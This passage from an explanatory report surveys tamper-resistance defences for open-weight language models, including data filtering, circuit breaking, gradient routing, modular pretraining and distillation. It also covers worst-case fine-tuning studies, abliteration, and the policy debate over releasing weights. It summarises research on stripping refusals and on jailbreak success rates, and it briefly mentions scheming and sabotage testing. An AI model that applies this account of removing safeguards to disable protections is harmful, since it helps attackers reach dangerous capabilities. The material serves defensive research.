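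The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Token filtering also made the models about ten times less likely to give correct answers to common health questions in their own words. Rathi and Radford also report that filtering was ten times more robust to harmful fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

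The figure of 7,000 shows how little medicine the model learned from the text left after filtering. It doesn't measure tamper resistance, because an attacker can supply the missing medical text directly, as the protein study did with viral sequences.

Researchers disagree about whether recovery gets relatively harder as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, which contradicts what Rathi and Radford found for language models. If the protein result holds for much larger models, reversing a filter could become expensive. None of these studies tested models with more than 6.9 billion weights, and dangerous knowledge matters most in large models.

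Anthropic has also tried filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to guessing, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered accuracy 46% of the way to guessing. Because accuracy in the Anthropic experiment was already close to guessing before filtering, the result is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a model with serious knowledge of the subject.

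Anthropic's experiment also showed that a filter can do well on labelled examples and badly in practice. A large model that judged documents by written instructions was the most accurate of several classifiers on artificial test documents. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. They left testing resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

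### Why filtering suits facts better than dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to write abuse or to go along with harmful requests. Specialist knowledge is precise, and a model can learn it only from the few documents that contain it, so removing them leaves a real gap in the model's knowledge. A propensity doesn't depend on particular facts, and examples of it appear throughout ordinary text.

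The available evidence fits this distinction. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, developed a method that includes filtering out harmful and toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues took two of that project's 1.7-billion-weight models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and fine-tuned both on 3,900 answers to harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant. It was also much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of other harmful requests and answers. These are small models, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

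When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, those with token filtering learned to do so better than the unfiltered one. A model can apparently learn that a subject is off limits without knowing much about it. Maini and colleagues had suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it, and filtering knowledge could have caused a similar problem, since a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject might not recognize which questions to refuse.

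Filtering can't easily produce a disposition such as honesty. Novels, court reports, history books and advice on spotting fraud all describe people lying. Filtering them out would remove much of what a model needs to understand people, and the model could still deceive someone by saying the opposite of what it knows. Fine-tuning can also change a disposition with less data than it would need to teach a model virology. In Qi and colleagues' first experiment, ten examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests.

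Filtering might still help against bad dispositions where they depend on specific knowledge. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe how an AI system could cheat on its training or sabotage its developers' work. A model that had never read them might be worse at such strategies, which would be an ordinary case of filtering knowledge. It might also be less inclined to try them, though this is much more speculative. Their experiment didn't test either effect.

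### What legitimate researchers lose

Much of the knowledge needed to misuse a virus is also needed to make a vaccine against it. A random sample of the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies", "memory b cells" and "bioinformatics". On a test set that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of the documents it caught were harmless. The strong filter removes every document the list catches. A model trained this way would be a poor assistant for many people who study infectious disease, and the general tests in the study would barely show it.

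A more precise filter would remove less of what these researchers need. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a classifier that removed a document only if it was more likely than not to be on an unwanted subject. This removed 0.9% of the web documents and 2.0% of the selected material, but they left the model out of their main tests, so we don't know how much protection remained. Chen and colleagues found that most of the damage from an overly strict filter was to ordinary chemistry and biology. In the protein study, removing 42 times as many sequences increased the loss on viral proteins by only about 60% in a model with 650 million weights. A narrow filter may therefore give much of the benefit.

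Legitimate users can also put the knowledge back. A provider that keeps the weights could let approved researchers use a filtered model with a database of the missing papers, so that the model can learn from them in its prompt. Another approach, still experimental, confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the weights during pretraining. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users. If a filtered protein model has open weights, a laboratory studying HIV could restore the knowledge itself for about $80, but nothing in the released weights could stop others from doing the same.

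## Can the two approaches be combined?

Filtering and edits to finished weights have different weaknesses. A filtered model can still use a dangerous paper that someone pastes into its prompt, and a model with circuit breaking loses its protection after a little fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried using both. Other researchers have merged the two approaches more closely, using the training procedure to control what the model learns and, in some cases, which weights store it.

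### Filtering plus circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models by training small LoRA matrices in six of the 32 layers. In a second version, they also disturbed the activations to provoke unwanted answers and trained the model to resist. They describe this as similar to TAR, except that the simulated attacker changes activations instead of weights.

Circuit breaking helped where filtering was weakest. Models with both defences resisted prompts containing sample questions and answers, and they were more resistant than the filtered models when the researchers disturbed their activations. Filtering provided nearly all of their resistance to fine-tuning, and circuit breaking added little or nothing.

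Circuit breaking also makes up for filtering's main weakness in the open-book test, where the prompt includes a summary containing the answer. Someone who can only write prompts therefore gets little help from a model with both defences.

An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model and then supply the summary. No model in the study withstood this, probably because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, which was the only obstacle to using the summary. The attacker then has much less need to teach the model biology, since the prompt contains the facts.

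O'Brien and colleagues tried to use false biology papers to improve on filtering, but it didn't work. They made two sets of papers. One contained errors meant to escape a non-expert's notice. For the other, a language model rewrote the papers drastically, with constant references to high-school cell biology. The failure was a surprise because Anthropic had earlier used invented documents to implant false beliefs in a model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that because each paper was rewritten separately, the errors didn't add up to a consistent false picture.

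### Storing knowledge where it can be deleted

A filter has to find the unwanted documents before training, and it is likely to miss some and remove some harmless ones. Knowledge localization keeps all the documents and controls which weights learn from them. Before release, the developer can delete the weights that learned from the unwanted documents.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed the approach that later studies build on. In its simplest form, training changes weight number j by

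new θ_j = θ_j − η · m_j(x) · g_j(x)

where g_j(x) is the gradient for that weight on example x, and m_j(x) is a mask that the developer chooses. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 stops the example from changing that weight. (Cloud and colleagues applied their masks slightly earlier in the calculation, to gradients passing back through the activations.)

They tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model learned from stories mentioning forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, directed learning from those stories into these neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A few more training steps on the other stories then repaired some of the damage caused by the deletion.

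When the researchers labelled every forest story, filtering resisted relearning best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after they accounted for the model's overall decline in performance. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and more so as more data was routed.

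Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage when labels are missing to what they call absorption. Labelled examples build useful features in the chosen weights. Those features also help the model predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one position in the activations, but the words most closely associated with that position also came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

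In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a chosen region. Deleting that region harmed the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of virology papers. After 32 steps of repair and brief retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on virology, compared with 0.032 on web text. So the method removed virology selectively, but only after the repair step, and retraining on two examples is a very weak attack.

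### Tolerating missing labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method. Their version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for the unwanted subject. It treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- For some of the text labelled as safe, the software switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
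- All other text trains the whole model normally.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

To measure how much unwanted knowledge escapes into the other weights, Shilov and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

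965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

A filter's leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Larger models leaked less, which is encouraging, but the models tested had only 8 million to 64 million weights.

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM removed more knowledge of biology than either filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. It also made the model slightly worse overall, by about as much as training with 5% less compute.

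They also fine-tuned the models until they did as well on biology as an ordinary model. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 with the weak filter, and 350 with either the strict filter or SGTM. Those 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of the amount in the original dataset, so an attacker would have to teach much of the subject again. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter may not mean much, because it recovered at the same pace in the later stages as a weakly filtered model that was equally poor at general text.

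### One training run, several models

Localization lets a developer produce both a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else from a single training run. Maiwald and colleagues name this as an advantage over filtering, which needs a separate run for each version. The developer has to guard the deleted weights as carefully as the full model, since anyone who obtained them could add them back to the reduced model.

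Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each sensitive subject beside the main MLP in every layer. The output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the main MLP, the other Es are the modules, and each m is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 otherwise. Text on a sensitive subject always updates its own module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. More frequent shared updates make the model better at everything, but they also let more of the sensitive subject into the shared weights.

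The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each of the four modules can be on or off, which gives 16 combinations. The researchers compared five of these with five models trained separately on filtered data and found similar results with a fifth of the training compute. Modules also worked together when several were on.

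A smaller experiment with children's stories shows the sizes of the effects more clearly. Roland and colleagues measured performance by compute ratio, roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown. A ratio of 0.8 means an ordinary model does equally well after 80% of its training. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, makes the model as uncertain as possible about unwanted text.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
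|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA added to a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even perfect filtering leaves a ratio of 0.78 here, because children's stories are very similar regardless of topic. GRAM stays close to filtering in every column, while retraining undoes almost all of MaxEnt's effect.

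The LoRA method in the table is a simpler alternative to GRAM. The developer trains one filtered model, then trains a removable set of LoRA matrices on each sensitive subject. With the 800-million-weight model, this worked about as well as GRAM for one subject at a time but usually got worse when the researchers switched on several sets together. GRAM's advantage was clearest when labels were missing. With a 400-million-weight model and half the labels removed, GRAM's compute ratio on the unwanted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the LoRA method. A developer with very good labels might reasonably prefer the LoRA method, which needs no change to pretraining beyond the filter.

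Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, both filtering and GRAM widened their gap with an ordinary model on the removed subjects, with little loss elsewhere. Resistance to retraining also improved with size, but partly because the attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject, which is a smaller share of the text a larger model would have been pretrained on. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used hundreds of times as much text. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as safety training, would preserve the separation between modules.

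Localization might help with behaviour as well as knowledge, which would matter because filtering is poor at removing bad dispositions. Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent to reach two kinds of square on a grid, one wanted and one unwanted, and routed learning about each into a different part of the network. The training software could only sometimes detect which kind of square the agent had reached. When it could do so for 5% of squares, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies this approach to much larger models, with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. It routes learning into adapters on a frozen, pretrained model, so a developer wouldn't have to repeat pretraining to use it.

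### Unlearning, then training a fresh model

A developer who already has an ordinary model can use distillation, which trains another model, the student, to imitate the original's output probabilities. Companies often do this to make smaller, cheaper models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* shows that distillation can also keep the original's hidden knowledge from passing to the student.

The researchers began with an ideal case. They trained two models of the same design, each with 100 million weights, one on English and Korean and the other on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. A third model, starting from random weights, learned to match the same outputs. All three behaved almost identically, but when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean,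 the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The same happened with 300-million-weight models that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Even a perfect edit to a model's behaviour can leave the old ability in its weights, and no test of its answers would reveal it. This is a problem for unlearning methods that adjust a finished model's outputs. Whether the ability remained depended on the weights the student started with. The student that started from random weights had no Korean ability to retain, and imitating a model without that ability gave it little chance to learn any Korean.

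In practice, a developer has no ideal model to imitate and has to use an unlearned one. The researchers tried this with gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU. In every case, the student resisted relearning better than its unlearned teacher, and some students were nearly as resistant as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The result depended on the quality of the unlearning. On arithmetic, RMU had left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep, and that teacher's student was less resistant than the others.

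Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), sets the student's starting weights to

(1 − α)·θ + α·β·N

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the original to discard. The student then learns to imitate the undamaged version. A higher α gives more resistance but takes more training to repair. For Korean, an α of 0.2 already helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

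At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. That compute is in addition to training the original model, so UNDO saves compute only compared with training twice. Its larger advantage is that the developer needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. The relearning tests ran for 500 steps at ten learning rates and counted the most successful attack. RepNoise lost much of its protection under the longer attacks in the same comparison.

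The results were weaker on a model that the researchers hadn't trained. They applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, Google's open-weight model with about two billion weights, to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP. It slowed relearning, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers blame too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Google had used for pretraining. A company that already plans to distil its model could use more text at little extra cost, but how well the method would then work is untested.

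Localization and distillation both aim to produce the model that perfect filtering would have produced, so they should share its weaknesses. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as with a filtered model. Fine-tuning on the missing material should also restore the knowledge, and it may require few resources where that material is public, as it was for the filtered protein models.

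## Who controls each defence, and what changes when the weights are open?

A defence helps only if someone who can apply it chooses to. The table shows who can apply, check and remove each kind of defence, and who bears the cost.

| Defence | Who can apply it | Who pays | Who can check it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | The developer | The developer, and users who need the missing knowledge | The developer; others only by testing the finished model | Anyone with the weights and suitable data |
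| Immunization, unlearning, circuit breaking | The developer, before release | The developer, and users if the model gets worse | Anyone with the weights | Anyone with the weights |
| KL anchor, added safe examples | Whoever runs the fine-tuning | Whoever runs the fine-tuning, and customers whose models learn less | Whoever runs the fine-tuning | Anyone who trains the weights later |
| Screening of requests, account bans | Whoever serves the model | Whoever serves the model | Mostly whoever serves the model | Anyone who runs their own copy |

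The defences in the last row change neither the weights nor the training, but hosts of closed models rely on them heavily. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that safeguards differ in how much control they require over where the model runs. The effects of data filtering, unlearning and refusal training are in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. Screening and bans need someone between the user and the model, so they don't apply when people run the model themselves.

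Open release makes some defences easier to check. The TAR and RepNoise developers had published their defended models, so Qi and colleagues could show how these defences fail. A customer of a hosted service can't see which training loss the provider used, so it has to trust the provider or guess from tests of the finished model.

Filtering training data and adding safe examples take little extra computing, so incentives may matter more than the expense. The developer of an open-weight model pays for the filtering, but the public gets most of the benefit, and users notice any loss of ability. A host has more reason to act because people will blame it if a customer's chatbot gives dangerous advice.

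### One customer, two machines

Customers can fine-tune Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights from Thinking Machines Lab, through the company's hosted service, Tinker, and anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants Inkling to answer customers' emails and has 5,000 old replies to train it on. Nobody has reread the replies, and some give careless advice about doses.

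A host could mix in safe examples or add an anchor, then test the finished model on questions about medicines before the public uses it. This test is important because adding safe examples didn't stop Kaczér and colleagues' models from giving bad medical advice. Once the model is running, the host can screen requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The pharmacies don't need to know anything about AI safety for this to work.

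How far a host can enforce defences depends on the service it sells. Tinker gives customers low-level control over training and lets them download the tuned model, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights*. Once a customer downloads the model, the host has no more control over it than over any other downloaded copy.

On a private machine, the pharmacies start with the same weights and the same 5,000 replies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists 16 H200 graphics processors as the hardware needed to run the model, or eight for a compressed version. At the $5 per processor-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, the full model would cost $80 an hour to run and the compressed version $40. Fine-tuning would normally take more memory than running the model. The pharmacies could use the same training constraints as a host, since the methods are public.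 But nobody will add them or test the result for the pharmacies, and Thinking Machines won't know that the tuned model exists.

The model card advises developers to add filters such as Llama Guard, which checks requests and answers for harmful content. The pharmacies would be wise to install one, but an attacker would leave it out. The only protection certain to be in the downloaded copy at the start is whatever Thinking Machines put into the weights. The card gives little detail about that protection. It mentions that filtering the training data may serve "to advance safety or other objectives", but doesn't name any subject the company removed. If the company later finds a fault, it can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch to it.

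With an open-weight model like Inkling, constraints on hosted fine-tuning therefore protect mainly against accidents. Someone who wants a harmful version has no reason to use a careful host when they can download the same weights. With a closed model, these constraints also work against attackers, who can't fine-tune it anywhere else unless they steal the weights.

### Measuring what refusals hide

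A developer deciding whether to release weights needs to know what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI looked at what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about the safety of their open-weight models. As of 2025, they found no sign that any of the three had tested this.

*TamperBench* shows that a model's safety score before tampering is a poor guide to its safety afterwards. The Inkling card compares nine models, six with open weights and three closed, on the StrongREJECT test of harmful requests. All nine score between 98.0% and 99.8%, so the open and closed models look equally safe, but these scores are for intact models.

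Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit removes a model's safeguards, either by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly, and compares the model before and after. It estimates

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model answers correctly, and compliance measures how readily it answers openly harmful requests. The safety gap is accuracy times compliance with the safeguards removed, minus the same product with them in place. The researchers used separate questions to measure each because a public list of dangerous questions with correct answers would be a hazard. For compliance, they generated 1,111 questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks and published them without answers.

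Suppose a small model gets 40% of the WMDP questions right and a large one gets 75%. Both comply with 4% of harmful requests before tampering and 90% afterwards. The gaps are then

0.40 × (0.90 − 0.04) ≈ 0.34 and 0.75 × (0.90 − 0.04) ≈ 0.65

The refusals are equally fragile in both models, but removing them exposes more knowledge in the larger one. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, and the amount of knowledge exposed grew with model size. In one series of tests, they removed the Llama models' safeguards by fine-tuning on just 51 harmful examples.

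The measure is crude. A model that knows no biology but answers every request would still score 0.25 by guessing. A correct choice among four options is also weak evidence that the model could give usable instructions, which is much harder. The measure is better suited to comparing versions of one model than to judging how dangerous any of them is.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a more demanding test before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

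Further training easily brought the model's refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. The researchers then trained it on specialist biology tasks with access to a web browser. Its scores on several biology tests rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing.

They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

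Fine-tuning for cybersecurity achieved little. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its score on the hardest puzzles rose only within the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulations of attacks on whole networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and misusing tools.

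The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models but would not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. If anything, the comparison overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the other open models had not received the same fine-tuning, which would probably have improved most of them too.

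But the test left out an important attack: training the model on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this might have made the model more capable. Maiwald and colleagues later reversed the filtering of their protein models this way with few resources, so a worst-case estimate should include it.

OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some other biology data, which seems to have had little effect. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this reduction. The near-total removal in *Deep Ignorance* had a much clearer effect, so a developer probably can't get the benefits of filtering by only partly reducing the data on a subject.

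The result can also become outdated. The weights stay public while fine-tuning methods and the software around models improve, so a model's worst case can get worse after release. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing open models. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level. Continuing to release weights safely would then probably require new defences against fine-tuning and more investment in protecting society.

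### Inkling and staged release

Thinking Machines Lab made a similar assessment before releasing Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organizations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. FAR.AI tested the model for dangerous weapons and hacking skills, and Apollo Research tested it for scheming and sabotage. The company also tested versions of the model with suppressed refusals.

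The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is again a comparison with available models, but the company says passing it isn't sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

Thinking Machines proposes releasing future models in stages. A developer might begin with a monitored service, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders, and widen access only when the evidence supports it. The developer can reverse every step except publishing the weights. Early stages can reveal how people use a model and give defenders time to prepare. They are less useful for predicting what will happen once anyone can change the weights, so developers also need to run worst-case tests.

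Thinking Machines also hopes to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence by choosing the pretraining data carefully or altering the model afterwards. It calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution", which fairly describes the evidence on filtering and unlearning.

The Chinese company Z.ai used a much shorter staged release for GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing with vetted security partners. Two weeks is long enough to find some serious faults in the model, but probably not to repair much of the software it could attack.

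### How common modified models are

People now remove refusals from open models on a large scale. Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove its ability to refuse, and new tools let people without specialist training do it. By May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models in July under several similar labels.

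*Free Software Easily Strips Guardrails From Meta, Google's Open AI Models* reports that one tool alone has produced more than 3,500 models with their safeguards removed, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. Both figures come from the tool's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who also says he stripped the safeguards from one of Google's Gemma models within 90 minutes of its release. The downloads don't show how many people use the models or what for.

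Developers can't fill that gap, because the models run on users' own computers. The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building, and a discussion on a crime forum about using such models for scam calls. It also mentions legitimate uses, including security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

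Some companies now sell these models. Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes Abliteration, a start-up that offers a version of GLM-5.3 for offensive hacking and security testing. The company removed the built-in refusals but still blocks some material, such as text about child sexual abuse. It is in effect the model's new host and sets its own rules about what to allow.

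Platforms that distribute weights also have some control. Hugging Face bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, but Stokel-Walker found that similar models remained, including others by the same creator. Removal doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, but it may still reduce harm, because a criminal who could strip a model's safeguards with some effort might not bother if no ready-made version were available.

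### What the law requires of someone who modifies a model

The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to, among other things, document how the model works and summarize its training data. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) is one such summary. It names the company as Inkling's provider and has a field for any earlier models that Inkling depends on, which the company marked as not applicable.

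Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification.

Removing safeguards takes far less computation than that. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used 305 million tokens. Pretraining used 550 billion, a third of which is about 183 billion, so the attack was roughly 600 times too small to reach the threshold. Abliteration requires no training. The rule will therefore rarely apply to people who strip safeguards, though other laws may still punish what they do with the result. The rule does make sense for dividing up paperwork, since it would be unreasonable to ask every business with a customized chatbot to document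 a whole model.

No US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to Sun Media. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for safety checks before release, but it doesn't cover open models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts the computation used for fine-tuning towards the threshold at which a model falls under the law. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require their safeguards to keep working after someone else modifies the model, and it would not normally cover a hobbyist who removes the refusals from a downloaded model.

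### Whether to release the weights

Disagreement about open weights has become more heated as the models have improved. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) contrasts Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, with Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Both have commercial interests in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the processors that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

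Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows what withholding a model can achieve. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected users because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But in August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it also had strong cyberattack skills. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

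The case for withholding weights relies on capability tests like these and on the many experiments in which fine-tuning removed safeguards. Together they are strong evidence that releasing a dangerous model makes its capabilities available to attackers. They don't show that one company can prevent this by withholding its own weights, since only four months separated Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

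Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That goes too far if defenders use the delay well, as they did with those 10,000 vulnerabilities. But a delay of a few months is far from a lasting barrier, and a longer delay would need other developers or their governments to cooperate.

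OpenAI and Thinking Machines have tried a middle way, releasing weights after worst-case tests and, in OpenAI's case, filtering. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes a tiered approach instead of a choice between open and closed. The middle way depends on tests that predict what attackers will be able to do and on defences that last. The evidence for it is strongest in biology, where filtering removes specialist knowledge that can be hard to restore.

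It is much weaker in cybersecurity. Breaking into computer systems relies heavily on general skill at programming and at carrying out long tasks, so a filter that removed those skills would also remove much of the reason for using the model. Developers can use tests to identify a strong hacking model and decide not to publish it, but none of the defences described here would make it safe to publish.

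Supporters of free release often argue that it distributes power more widely. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they stop a few companies from controlling the technology. Weidmann thinks that giving only the powerful access to unrestricted models would lock in existing power structures forever. Fine-tuning experiments can't settle this argument, because someone could accept every result about fragile safeguards and still consider concentrated power the greater danger.

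They also point to the lack of known disasters. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, noted on October 6, 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Lambert saw this as weakening the case for a ban. This is fairly weak evidence, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer. Later that month, a wave of critical software vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" led Lambert to reconsider. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes it as the moment the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. Lambert still sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working, since they are rushing to patch the flaws.

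If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, investing in society's defences makes sense whatever developers decide about weights. Open models can contribute to those defences, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 could help people secure their own systems. This argument for free release is strongest for software, where a developer can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it, though many users are slow to install the fix. It is weaker for biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. A few months' warning that an open model could help someone make a dangerous virus would therefore give defenders far less chance to prepare.
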